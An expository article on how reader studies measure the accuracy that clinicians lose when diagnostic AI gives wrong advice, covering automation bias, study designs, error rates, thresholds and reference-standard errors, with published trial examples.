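# Measuring how much accuracy clinicians lose when diagnostic AI is wrong

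## Reader studies and the basic measures

In a reader study, clinicians, called readers, diagnose a fixed set of cases whose true diagnoses the investigators already know. The cases may be mammograms, chest X-rays, electrocardiograms or anything else a clinician interprets. Developers and researchers use reader studies to test diagnostic AI, which is software that takes in an image or a recording and returns a diagnosis, a score or a mark on a suspicious spot. Readers diagnose the cases with and without the software's output, and the investigators compare the two sets of answers.

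Reader studies usually report average accuracy over all cases as their main result. Because the AI is normally right on most cases, this average mostly reflects how readers perform with good advice. A reader who would have spotted a tumor without the AI may miss it because the AI didn't mark it, and a study can report a sizable overall improvement despite many such errors. To measure that loss, investigators have to separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong and score readers on each group.

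Testing the software alone is not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, argues that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate clinicians. In one randomized trial it covers, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent.

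### Cases, readers and the reference standard

A reader study draws cases from an archive and includes far more disease than a clinic would see. Investigators could instead watch clinicians use the AI on real patients, but disease is often rare. In the Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Observing 1,000 real screens would therefore yield about half a dozen cancers, and fewer still that the AI missed.

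The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, accepts this as a possible substitute for a field test. The FDA gives this advice in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a non-binding guidance document on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images, but much of it applies to other diagnostic AI. The guidance also warns that readers know no patient's care depends on their answers, and that they may change how readily they call a case abnormal if they sense that the set contains many cases of disease.

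Scoring needs a reference standard, the diagnosis that investigators treat as true. It may come from a biopsy, a laboratory test, later imaging or the judgment of expert clinicians. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, for instance, counted a case as positive if the patient had cancer within two years of the scan. When experts set the reference standard, the FDA advises that they not also serve as readers. It also advises investigators to fix the scoring rule before the study begins, including, for example, whether a reader who marks the wrong spot on a cancerous image has found the cancer.

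Most studies use a multi-reader multi-case design, in which several readers each interpret many cases, because results from one radiologist or one scan reveal little about other radiologists or scans. Gallas (2022), in *Reader Study Designs and Analysis*, an FDA tutorial, explains that the statistical analysis for this design accounts for variation among both readers and cases, so the results can generalize beyond the people and images in the study.

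In a fully crossed design, every reader interprets every case, so ten readers and 100 cases yield 1,000 readings without AI and 1,000 with it. According to the FDA, this design gives the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. A split-plot design instead divides the cases among groups of readers, so each reader interprets fewer. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that in either design, the readers should resemble those who would do the job in practice and should not know the patients' true diagnoses or how common disease is in the set.

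### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

Suppose one reader goes through 100 cases, of which 40 show disease. The counts below are invented.

| Reader's answer | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| "Disease" | 32 | 6 |
| "No disease" | 8 | 54 |
| Total | 40 | 60 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, here 32 of 40, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the reader calls disease-free, here 54 of 60, or 90 percent. The 8 missed cases are false negatives, and the 6 false alarms are false positives. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here 86 of 100 (32 plus 54), or 86 percent.

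Accuracy is convenient because it is a single number, but it depends on the mix of cases. If the same reader, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, read a set with only 10 diseased cases in 100, their accuracy would be 89 percent. Someone who called every case in that set healthy would score 90 percent and miss all 10 diseased cases.

Many studies also ask readers to rate their suspicion on a scale, such as 0 to 100. Investigators can use the ratings to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold for calling a case diseased changes. The FDA recommends reporting a summary of this curve, along with sensitivity and specificity, as part of the main analysis. It wants sensitivity and specificity to come from an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall a patient for more tests, and not from the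 ratings. Investigators need the same kind of decision to classify answers as right or wrong.

### Reading with and without the AI

In a sequential design, a reader studies a case alone and records an answer, then sees the AI output and may revise the answer. Both answers come from the same person within minutes of each other, which keeps random variation low and records every change of answer. According to the FDA guidance, this design has two weaknesses. The aided answer benefits from extra time with the case, regardless of what the AI contributes. Readers who know that help is coming may also put less effort into the unaided answer, which would make the AI look better than it is. To counter this, the guidance suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the unaided reading, and telling readers only after they have recorded their answer.

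In a concurrent design, readers see the AI output from the start. This is closer to how many clinics would use the software, but it leaves no unaided answer for comparison, so the unaided reading has to happen on another occasion or come from other people. The usual solution is a crossover, in which each reader interprets half the cases with AI and half without, waits, and then rereads them all with the conditions swapped. Anything specific to one session, such as fatigue or growing familiarity with the task, affects both conditions and cancels out in the comparison.

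The wait, called the washout period, is meant to let readers forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, and the lung-screening study used one month. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a crossover study with nine readers, the washout averaged 45 days.

These labels leave out other details that can affect how much readers rely on the AI. To build trust in the AI, investigators in the aneurysm study first showed readers five cases in which it was right. They also instructed readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Both choices plausibly make readers rely on the AI more. A sequential study plausibly does the opposite, since a reader who has already committed to an answer may be harder to sway. Accuracy losses from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

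A study can also combine designs. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays first without and then with one version of the software. After a month, they repeated both readings with another version. Each radiologist saw every image four times, with the unaided reading always first in each session, and the investigators did not correct for the repeated exposure.

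### The four cells

A case is AI-correct if the AI output shown to readers agrees with the reference standard, and AI-incorrect if it disagrees. The label belongs to the case, so it also applies to unaided readings, where readers don't see the output. Combining the two kinds of case with the two reading conditions, aided and unaided, gives four cells, which the rest of the method builds on. The numbers here are invented for an example with ten readers and 100 cases, in which the AI is wrong on ten of the cases.

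| | Unaided | Aided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-correct cases (900 readings per condition) | 720 correct (80%) | 810 correct (90%) | Gain: 10 points |
| AI-incorrect cases (100 readings per condition) | 60 correct (60%) | 40 correct (40%) | Loss: 20 points |

The gain, written *g*, is aided minus unaided accuracy on the AI-correct cases. The loss, *l*, is unaided minus aided accuracy on the AI-incorrect cases. The subtractions run in opposite directions so that both measures are positive when, as expected, good advice helps and bad advice hurts. Either can be negative in real data. Average accuracy in this example rises from 78 to 85 percent, but those two averages don't show that readers lost a third of their correct answers on the cases where the AI was wrong.

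A study that reports only the aided column can make wrong advice look more harmful than it was. Readers with AI scored 90 percent when it was right and 40 percent when it was wrong, but bad advice doesn't account for the whole 50-point gap. Cases that AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, and the same readers working alone scored 20 points lower on those cases than on the ones AI got right. The harm from the advice is the 20-point drop along the bottom row, from 60 percent without AI to 40 percent with it.

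The usual name for the cause of such a drop is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking or judging for oneself. A much-used definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a machine's wrong instruction. In a reader study, missing a cancer that the software left unmarked would be an omission error, and recalling a patient needlessly because of a false mark would be a commission error.

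Loss is a difference between two percentages, and automation bias is one explanation for it. A study can establish the loss without showing that automation bias caused it.

### Where the question came from

Research on automation bias began in aviation, and concern about it reached medicine well before the deep learning used in current diagnostic AI. Electrocardiographs have long printed a computer's interpretation next to the heart tracing. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes a trial in which 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine interpreted a tracing and chose how to manage the patient. The trial started from the premise that computer misreadings are common and make physicians' own readings worse. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) reports that when the computer offered a single diagnosis,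 accuracy rose if the diagnosis was correct and fell substantially if it was not.

Most of the early numbers come from mammography. From around 2000, computer-aided detection systems placed marks, or prompts, on suspicious areas of a mammogram so that readers would not overlook them. The trade publication Patient Care reported one study of visible masses that measured readers' sensitivity to cancers appearing within a year. When the computer had marked the mass, sensitivity rose from 82.7 percent unaided to 83.1 percent aided, a gain of 0.4 points. When the computer had left the mass unmarked, sensitivity fell from 37.4 to 30.1 percent, a loss of 7.3 points. *The message matters* summarizes several later experiments with the same pattern, and adds that false marks on healthy tissue led to more false alarms.

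In Britain, Taylor and colleagues had 50 readers interpret 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, with and without prompts from computer-aided detection software, and found no significant change in sensitivity or specificity. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined how readers behaved when the software failed. Because the software had missed only about 16 of the trial's cancers, the researchers assembled a new set of 60 mammograms in which it missed 20 of 30 cancers. They gave this set, with prompts, to 20 readers from the original trial, who caught 52 percent of the cancers.

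That figure alone could not show whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see. The investigators had not planned an unaided arm, but they added one afterwards with 19 other readers and found that both explanations held. On cancers that the software had left unmarked, unaided readers were right 46 percent of the time and aided readers 21 percent. On cancers where it had marked only the wrong place, unaided readers were right 66 percent of the time and aided readers 53 percent.

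Different people did the aided and unaided reading, and they were not randomly assigned, which weakens the comparison. Aided readers also did worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly (81 versus 90 percent, not a statistically significant difference), and they were somewhat better at clearing healthy cases. A group that was simply more reluctant to recall patients would produce much the same pattern. Reluctance alone does not explain the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers as well, and that gap was the largest.

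Alberdi and colleagues suggested two explanations for the effect of the missing prompts. Readers may have searched an unmarked mammogram less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the absence of a prompt as reassurance that it was harmless, using a detection aid as a diagnostic one. Both habits are understandable. The software placed about two prompts on an average case, most of them false, so a mammogram with no prompts was more likely to be normal. Readers who relied on that would be right most of the time but would still miss the cancers that the software missed.

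Nine years later, some of the same researchers reanalysed the original British trial, in which each reader had seen every case with and without computer prompts. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) graded each cancer by how many unaided readers had missed it, and each reader by unaided skill at telling cancers from normal cases. For the 44 less skilled readers, prompts raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, prompts lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the cutoffs for case difficulty and reader skill after seeing the data, so the exact effect sizes deserve little weight. Still, the analysis found both benefit and harm, neither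 of which had shown in the trial's average result.

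## How a low AI error rate hides losses in the average

Average accuracy combines accuracy on AI-correct cases with accuracy on AI-incorrect cases, and the AI error rate sets how much each counts. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of the cases, AI-correct cases make up the remaining 1 − *e*. For either reading condition, aided or unaided:

accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy on AI-correct cases + *e* × accuracy on AI-incorrect cases

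Subtracting the unaided version from the aided one turns the first accuracy into the gain, *g*, and the second into the loss, *l*, with a minus sign:

average change = (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*

The formula is exact when the same readers interpret the same cases in both conditions. In the earlier invented example, it gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 points, which matches the rise from 78 to 85 percent.

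Now suppose that good advice adds 5 points and bad advice costs 30.

| AI error rate | Contribution of AI-correct cases | Contribution of AI-incorrect cases | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +4.9 points | −0.6 points | +4.3 points |
| 5% | +4.75 points | −1.5 points | +3.25 points |
| 10% | +4.5 points | −3.0 points | +1.5 points |

In every row, readers lose 30 correct answers for every 100 readings with wrong advice. At a 2 percent error rate, this loss reduces the average gain only from 4.9 points to 4.3, a difference that few reader studies are large enough to detect. At a high enough error rate, called the break-even rate, the losses from wrong advice cancel the gains from correct advice, and the AI no longer helps on average.

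The table keeps the gain and the loss fixed while the error rate changes, but in practice they may change too. A better AI gets different cases wrong, and readers may trust it more. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who takes a weighted sum of their own evidence and the AI's. In that model, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. This could not happen if the gain and the loss were fixed and positive, because a lower error rate would then always raise the average. Investigators who test a new version of an AI therefore need to measure the gain and the loss again.

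### The PulmoFoundation trial

A recent trial reported enough detail to apply the formula to real readers. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested PulmoFoundation, a model that interprets microscope slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, four senior and four junior, diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model's help, with a four-week washout in between. Each case belonged to one of four tasks:

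- deciding whether a tumor in a biopsy began in the lung or spread there (129 cases)
- telling benign from malignant tissue in frozen sections, which pathologists examine during surgery, using cases with an uncertain diagnosis (99 cases)
- telling adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, two common types of lung cancer (270 cases)
- identifying the organ where a tumor began (160 cases)

In the aided condition, the pathologists saw the model's predicted diagnosis but not how confident the model was.

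Accuracy over the 5,264 paired readings rose from 83.2 to 91.7 percent. All eight pathologists improved, the junior ones by 12.5 points on average and the senior ones by 4.4. The displayed prediction was wrong on only 15 cases, or 120 readings in each condition (2.3 percent of the total). The four cells can be filled in from the published counts.

| | Unaided | Aided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
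| AI-correct cases (5,144 readings per condition) | 4,347 correct (84.5%) | 4,800 correct (93.3%) | Gain: 8.8 points |
| AI-incorrect cases (120 readings per condition) | 34 correct (28.3%) | 26 correct (21.7%) | Loss: 6.7 points |

The AI-correct cases raised average accuracy by 8.6 points, and the AI-incorrect cases lowered it by 0.15. If the pathologists had lost all 34 of their correct answers on the AI-incorrect cases, average accuracy would still have risen by 8.0 points. So the average would differ by only about half a point between wrong advice that did no net harm and wrong advice that eliminated every correct answer on those cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for aided accuracy alone, 90.9 to 92.4 percent, is 1.5 points wide.

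The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings done with the model's wrong prediction on screen. In 93, or 77.5 percent, their diagnosis matched the model's wrong one, and in the last reading they were wrong in a different way. Guo and colleagues describe the 93 as adopting the model's error, but in 81 of them the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, probably in large part because the cases were hard. Three of the four tasks also allowed only two answers, so on those tasks any wrong answer to a case the model got wrong had to match the model's. The 77.5 percent is therefore a poor measure of how often the model changed a pathologist's mind.

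In the remaining 12 readings, a pathologist was right unaided but gave the model's wrong diagnosis when aided. These can look negligible or alarming, depending on the denominator.

| Share | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 12 of all 5,264 readings (0.2%) | How often did this happen across the whole set of cases? |
| 12 of the 120 AI-incorrect readings (10%) | How often did it happen when the AI was wrong? |
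| 12 of the 34 AI-incorrect readings that were right unaided (35%) | How often did it happen when the AI was wrong and there was a right answer to lose? |

The 0.2 percent figure depends heavily on the AI error rate. If the model had been wrong four times as often on similar cases, the figure would have been about four times as large. The 10 percent figure doesn't depend on the error rate, but it stays low if pathologists find the AI-incorrect cases too hard to get right on their own. The 35 percent figure comes closest to measuring how well pathologists keep a correct diagnosis when the AI contradicts it.

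Guo and colleagues report the first two percentages, and the third follows from their counts, since the pathologists kept 22 of their correct diagnoses and gave up 12. When a study omits the number kept, it may still be possible to calculate a lower bound on the share given up. Here, 26 aided readings were correct, so the pathologists could have kept at most 26 correct diagnoses. With 12 given up, they had at most 38 to begin with, so the share given up was at least 12 of 38, or 32 percent.

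The 35 percent figure is imprecise because it rests on 34 readings of no more than 15 cases. Pathologists gave up 5 of 16 correct answers on the biopsy task, none of 3 on frozen sections, 4 of 6 on cancer type and 3 of 9 on tumor origin. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people who read the same slide twice do not always reach the same diagnosis. The trial recorded 32 changes from right to wrong, and wrong advice cannot explain 20 of them because the model's prediction was correct.

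### Why practice may bring more AI errors

The error rate of 2.3 percent comes from the trial's 658 cases, and the model may be wrong more often elsewhere, partly because investigators often test AI on cleaner and more typical images than clinics produce. *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, a roadmap from a working group on prostate imaging, warns that diagnostic AI performs worse on images with artefacts, such as blurring from movement, and on scans made with unfamiliar settings. It adds that AI often depends more on image quality than human readers do, because experience helps people compensate for flaws.

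Investigators can also make an AI look more accurate than it is by how they analyze the results. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, found selection bias to be a main concern in 10 of them. In 6, it raised the concern that investigators had chosen the AI's threshold for calling a case diseased after seeing the results. A threshold tuned to one set of cases will usually produce more errors on new cases.

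Test cases also often come from the same hospitals as the training data. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), discussing software that finds lung nodules, points out that other hospitals may have different scanners, settings and patients. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, could compare performance on internal and external data in 77 studies. Performance was 6 percent lower on average on external data, with results ranging from 4 percent better to 44 percent worse. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites another review in which most models did worse on external data, almost a quarter of them by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

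PulmoFoundation shows the same unevenness. In telling benign from malignant biopsies, a task outside the reader trial, it was wrong on about 6 percent of test cases from Nanfang Hospital and 13 percent from another hospital. It was also worse at telling lung tumors from metastases in surgical specimens at two other hospitals. However, it was slightly better at distinguishing adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma on outside data than on Nanfang's.

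Exclusions can remove difficult cases before anyone counts errors. In a separate study of PulmoFoundation on consecutive patients, the investigators excluded 136 of 386 biopsy patients because they had no definitive diagnosis to score the AI against. In practice, a pathologist would still have to interpret those biopsies. Poor image quality is another common reason for exclusion, and it can be a sign of disease. In *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, about a fifth of patients lacked the reference measurement needed to score the AI, which the investigators linked to poor images. Of those patients, 10.0 percent had a detached retina, compared with 1.2 percent of the others.

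*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of AI for a common cause of vision loss, warns that excluding ungradable images can make AI look more accurate than it is, though this doesn't always happen. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, the software's error rate rose from 10.7 percent (36 of 336 patients) to 11.7 percent (32 of 274) when the investigators removed poor images.

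Even a representative test set can go out of date. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on monitoring medical AI, the FDA noted that developers mostly test such software on past cases or fixed benchmarks, methods that are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Performance can decline as patients, equipment and clinical practice change, a problem known as drift. *From model failure to system harm* cites an increase over time in false positives from a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration.

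Routine software changes can cause drift. *The impact of updated imaging software* found that some breast cancer models performed well after an update to ultrasound software, while others generalized poorly. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that performance differed between versions of a standard programming library because the versions processed images differently. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites an analysis in which 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset, from several fields, got worse over time. It cautions that this is not an estimate for pathology and that decline is not inevitable.

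### When a small average harm is the right summary

A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI reasonably cares about the total effect on its patients. Guo and colleagues attribute the low overall harm in their trial to the model's high accuracy, and their results support this: per 1,000 readings, the pathologists gained 86 correct diagnoses on AI-correct cases and lost 1.5 on AI-incorrect ones. If the model is wrong as rarely in routine use, and on similar cases, patients would experience the same small average harm. The 35 percent figure would still be accurate for a rare event.

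Error rates in routine use can be that low. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) studied FDA-cleared software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Over two years at 17 facilities, it was wrong on 2.2 percent of 30,678 scans. In the test behind its clearance, it had been wrong on at least 5 percent of cases. The error rate was lower in routine use even though the software found a smaller share of the clots, 86.8 percent compared with 94.9 percent in the test. This was because only about one scan in ten showed a clot, and the software was almost always right about the rest.

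The true error rate is probably somewhat higher than 2.2 percent. Mansuri and colleagues left out 24 percent of the scans because the radiologist's report was inconclusive or described the image quality as inadequate. Their reference standard also came from radiologists who had seen the software's output, so a clot that both missed would count as a correct negative. The error rate can also be much higher among sick patients than it is overall. In this study, the software missed 13 percent of the clots that radiologists reported.

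If PulmoFoundation were wrong on 10 percent of cases, a much higher error rate than in the trial, average accuracy would still rise by 7.3 points, assuming the gain when the model is right and the loss when it is wrong stayed the same. But the loss in the trial was small partly because the pathologists were right unaided on only 28 percent of the AI-incorrect readings, so they had few correct answers to lose. A new scanner or a staining problem could make the model fail on cases that pathologists find easy. If they were right unaided on 85 percent of those cases and again gave up 35 percent of their correct answers, the loss would be about 30 points, and average accuracy would rise by 4.9 points instead of 7.3. Pathologists might well resist wrong advice more firmly on easy cases, but the trial provides little evidence on this because it had only 15 AI errors, most of them on hard cases.

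## Deciding when the AI and the reader count as wrong

PulmoFoundation gave one diagnosis per case, which either matched the reference standard or didn't. Other AI output can be harder to score. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI with 1,258 British mammogram readers. In one case, the AI marked a 17 mm cancer but scored it only 7 out of 100, below the developer's threshold of 10 for recalling a patient. The AI gave a 15 to a spot behind the nipple that few or no readers had found suspicious.

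The AI was right that the breast needed a recall, but it didn't flag the cancer. With a threshold of 5, it would have done both. Investigators have to choose a threshold and decide whether a case like this counts as AI-correct before they sort the cases or see any results.

### Patients, images and lesions

Investigators can score the AI's output per patient, per image or per lesion (a single abnormal spot, such as a tumor). The FDA recommends choosing the unit based on the software's intended use and its expected effect on practice. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, the AI missed 13 of 96 lesions. The missed lesions were in 9 of the 78 patients, and the AI found nothing in 7 of those 9. The same output therefore contains 13 errors if investigators count missed lesions, 9 if they count patients with any missed lesion, and 7 if they count only those patients in whom the AI found nothing.

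Scoring per patient or per breast can hide harm. In the study by Taib and colleagues, one breast contained three cancers. The AI flagged two and missed the third, as did 63 percent of human readers. Finding the third could have changed the operation from removing part of the breast to removing all of it. Scoring per breast would still count the AI as correct. If a reader would have found the third cancer without the AI, but stopped looking after seeing its two marks, the measured loss of accuracy would not include that miss.

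Scoring per lesion would count that error, but a healthy breast has no lesions to score, so Taib and colleagues counted false alarms per breast. When an AI gives a result for each image, investigators need a rule for combining those results into one per examination. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, an examination counted as positive if the AI flagged any of its images. Under that rule, an AI that flags the wrong image of a patient with a fracture still counts as correct. Investigators can also report results for more than one unit. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reported agreement per examination, per image and per fracture.

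### Thresholds

Many systems calculate a score and mark a finding only if the score reaches a threshold. When Taib and colleagues lowered the threshold from 10 to 4.5, the AI missed 25 of 318 cancerous breasts instead of 36, but false alarms rose from 111 to roughly 184 among the 882 breasts without cancer. The AI's overall error rate therefore rose from 12 to 17 percent.

The AI's threshold for marking a finding also affects the measured loss. In this invented example, ten readers look at three mammograms with cancer, first without AI and then with software that marks anything scoring at or above a threshold of either 10 or 5.

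| Cancer | AI score | Correct unaided | Correct aided, threshold 10 | Correct aided, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 (no mark) | 1 of 10 (no mark) |
| B | 7 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 (no mark) | 9 of 10 (marked) |
| C | 40 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 (marked) | 9 of 10 (marked) |

With a threshold of 10, cancers A and B are AI-incorrect. Accuracy on them falls from 55 percent unaided to 30 percent aided, a loss of 25 points. With a threshold of 5, the software marks cancer B, so only A remains AI-incorrect. Readers now give 19 correct answers instead of 15, but the measured loss rises to 40 points because the missing mark lowers accuracy more on A than on B.

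Investigators must label cases using the threshold that applied when readers saw the output. If they showed readers the output at a threshold of 10 and later relabeled the cases at 5, they would count the AI as correct on cancer B even though it had not flagged that cancer for readers. Readers also respond to the setting. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, radiologists had higher specificity for lung opacities with the version tuned for specificity, while their sensitivity did not differ significantly.

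Studies choose thresholds in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, examined the threshold in nine studies. Three matched the AI's specificity to that of human readers, and four used a threshold from the vendor or built into the model. The other two tuned the threshold to their own test data, which inflates accuracy. The share of cases flagged at a fixed threshold can also vary with the equipment. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that one threshold flagged 5.0 percent of cases from one manufacturer's machines and 23.5 percent from another's.

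### The right finding in the wrong place

An AI can correctly call a mammogram suspicious while marking healthy tissue. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, studied 120 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. The AI had given all 120 earlier screening mammograms its highest risk score. Its marks matched the cancer's location in at least one of the two standard views in 93 cases, and in both views in only 26. The AI was right 120, 93 or 26 times, depending on whether the rule requires no location match, a match in at least one view, or a match in both.

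Investigators also have to decide how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as correct. The FDA's options include requiring the mark to overlap the lesion, or comparing the center of one with the boundary of the other. *Artificial intelligence software to detect small hepatic lesions on hepatobiliary-phase images* accepted a reader's mark if its center was within 3 mm of the lesion's center and within three-quarters of the lesion's diameter.

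The same rule for what counts as wrong should apply to the AI and to readers. Otherwise, a reader who follows a false mark and recalls a woman with cancer elsewhere in the breast would count as correct, even though the mark could lead to a biopsy of the wrong spot.

### Near misses, ranked lists and free text

Radiologists classify breast imaging findings on a standard scale called BI-RADS, on which higher categories generally mean greater suspicion of cancer. Categories 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy. If the AI assigns category 4 and the reference standard is category 5, exact matching counts an error that would not change the patient's next step. Categories 3 and 4 are also adjacent, but a 3 usually leads to a follow-up scan, so confusing them can delay a cancer diagnosis. Investigators should therefore group categories by what happens to the patient, not by how close they are on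 the scale.

Researchers can also grade errors by severity. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, expert radiologists classed errors on CT scans as minor, intermediate or major by their likely effect on care. Missing a simple cyst smaller than 5 mm was minor, and missing a liver or kidney mass was major. A reader study could then report the loss of accuracy separately for major errors.

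Some AI systems return a ranked list of diagnoses. If the right one is third, the AI is wrong under a rule that counts only the first entry and right under a rule that counts the whole list. Neither rule describes the advice well, because the list reminds readers of the right diagnosis while steering them toward another. With enough cases, investigators can group the lists by whether the right diagnosis is first, lower down or missing. If there are too few cases for that, counting only the first entry is probably better when readers must also give a single diagnosis.

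An AI's free-text answer can combine a correct diagnosis with a harmful recommendation. Investigators can label each claim that bears on a question readers have to answer, so the AI may count as correct on diagnosis and wrong on treatment in the same case. This labeling takes human judgment, and the FDA asks sponsors who rely on human scorers to report the scorers' number, qualifications and instructions, and how disagreements are handled. When readers question a chatbot in their own words, they may get different answers about the same case, so investigators have to label each reading instead of each case.

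### When the reference standard is wrong

If the AI is right and the reference standard is wrong, the case goes into the AI-incorrect group, and readers who rightly follow the AI count as misled. When the AI is accurate overall, these cases can make up much of that group.

Suppose an AI gives the correct yes-or-no diagnosis in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the reference standard is wrong in 2 percent of cases, whether or not the AI is right. Then 19 of the AI's correct answers count as wrong, and 1 of its 50 wrong answers counts as correct. The AI-incorrect group has 68 cases, and in 19 of them (28 percent) the AI was right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula:

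measured accuracy = *s* × true accuracy + *f* × (1 − true accuracy)

Here *s* is the share of correct AI answers that the reference standard scores as correct, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that it scores as correct. In the example, the AI's apparent accuracy is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2 percent, so its error rate appears to be 6.8 percent instead of 5 percent.

Mislabeled cases also change the measured loss. If the AI raises readers' true accuracy by 10 points on the 19 mislabeled cases, the study records a 10-point drop on them. The measured loss across all 68 cases would then be about 3 points if wrong advice did no harm on the other 49, and about 24 points if it lowered accuracy on those 49 by 30 points.

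Reference standards based on clinicians' opinions can be wrong often enough to matter. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, an ophthalmologist re-examined 328 cases that the AI had flagged for referral and a general practitioner had not. The ophthalmologist agreed with the AI on 306 of them (93 percent), although the investigators had picked borderline cases. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, at least one algorithm found eight brain hemorrhages that both radiologists had missed. If the two radiologists' agreement had been the reference standard, those eight findings would have counted as false alarms.

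The investigators in the hemorrhage study rechecked every scan that a radiologist or an algorithm had called positive. As in the lung-clot study, a scan would still count as healthy if everyone had missed the finding. Rechecking only AI-incorrect cases creates a similar problem. In the 1,000-case example, it could catch the 19 mislabeled cases but not the one AI error that had been counted as correct. Investigators should therefore also recheck a sample of AI-correct cases, using experts who cannot see the AI's output. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary, criticizes a study that counted the AI's opinion toward the reference standard, which is circular.

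The length of follow-up also affects whether the AI counts as wrong. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, looked back at women with breast cancer whose two previous mammograms had received high AI risk scores. Four years before diagnosis, the marks of two AI models matched the site of the later cancer in 61 and 57 percent of cases. With two years of follow-up, those marks would count as false alarms. But on 89 percent of the correctly marked mammograms, radiologists who knew where the cancer later appeared still saw nothing there or only non-specific signs. It is debatable whether a reader who dismissed such a mark made a mistake.

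Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, measured the effect directly by scoring the same answers against two reference standards. They asked 51 high school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. One standard used the labels in a public archive, and the other used the judgments of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel judged 23 images to be borderline. Of the other 27, it found osteoarthritis in five that were labeled healthy in the archive.

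On three of those five images, the AI had also indicated arthritis, so 101 readings that followed it changed from misled to correct. On the other two, the AI had indicated a healthy knee, so 51 readings changed from correct to misled. Across the 27 images, the share of readings in which students followed wrong advice fell from 11.4 to 7.8 percent, although the students' answers stayed the same. The panel members often disagreed at first, so their labels are not necessarily closer to the truth.

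How Baltay and colleagues classified the borderline images also changed the number and type of errors. If they counted these images as healthy, 354 readings followed wrong advice, and 247 of those were false alarms. If they counted them as arthritic, 533 readings followed wrong advice, and all of those were missed disease.

### Diagnosis or management

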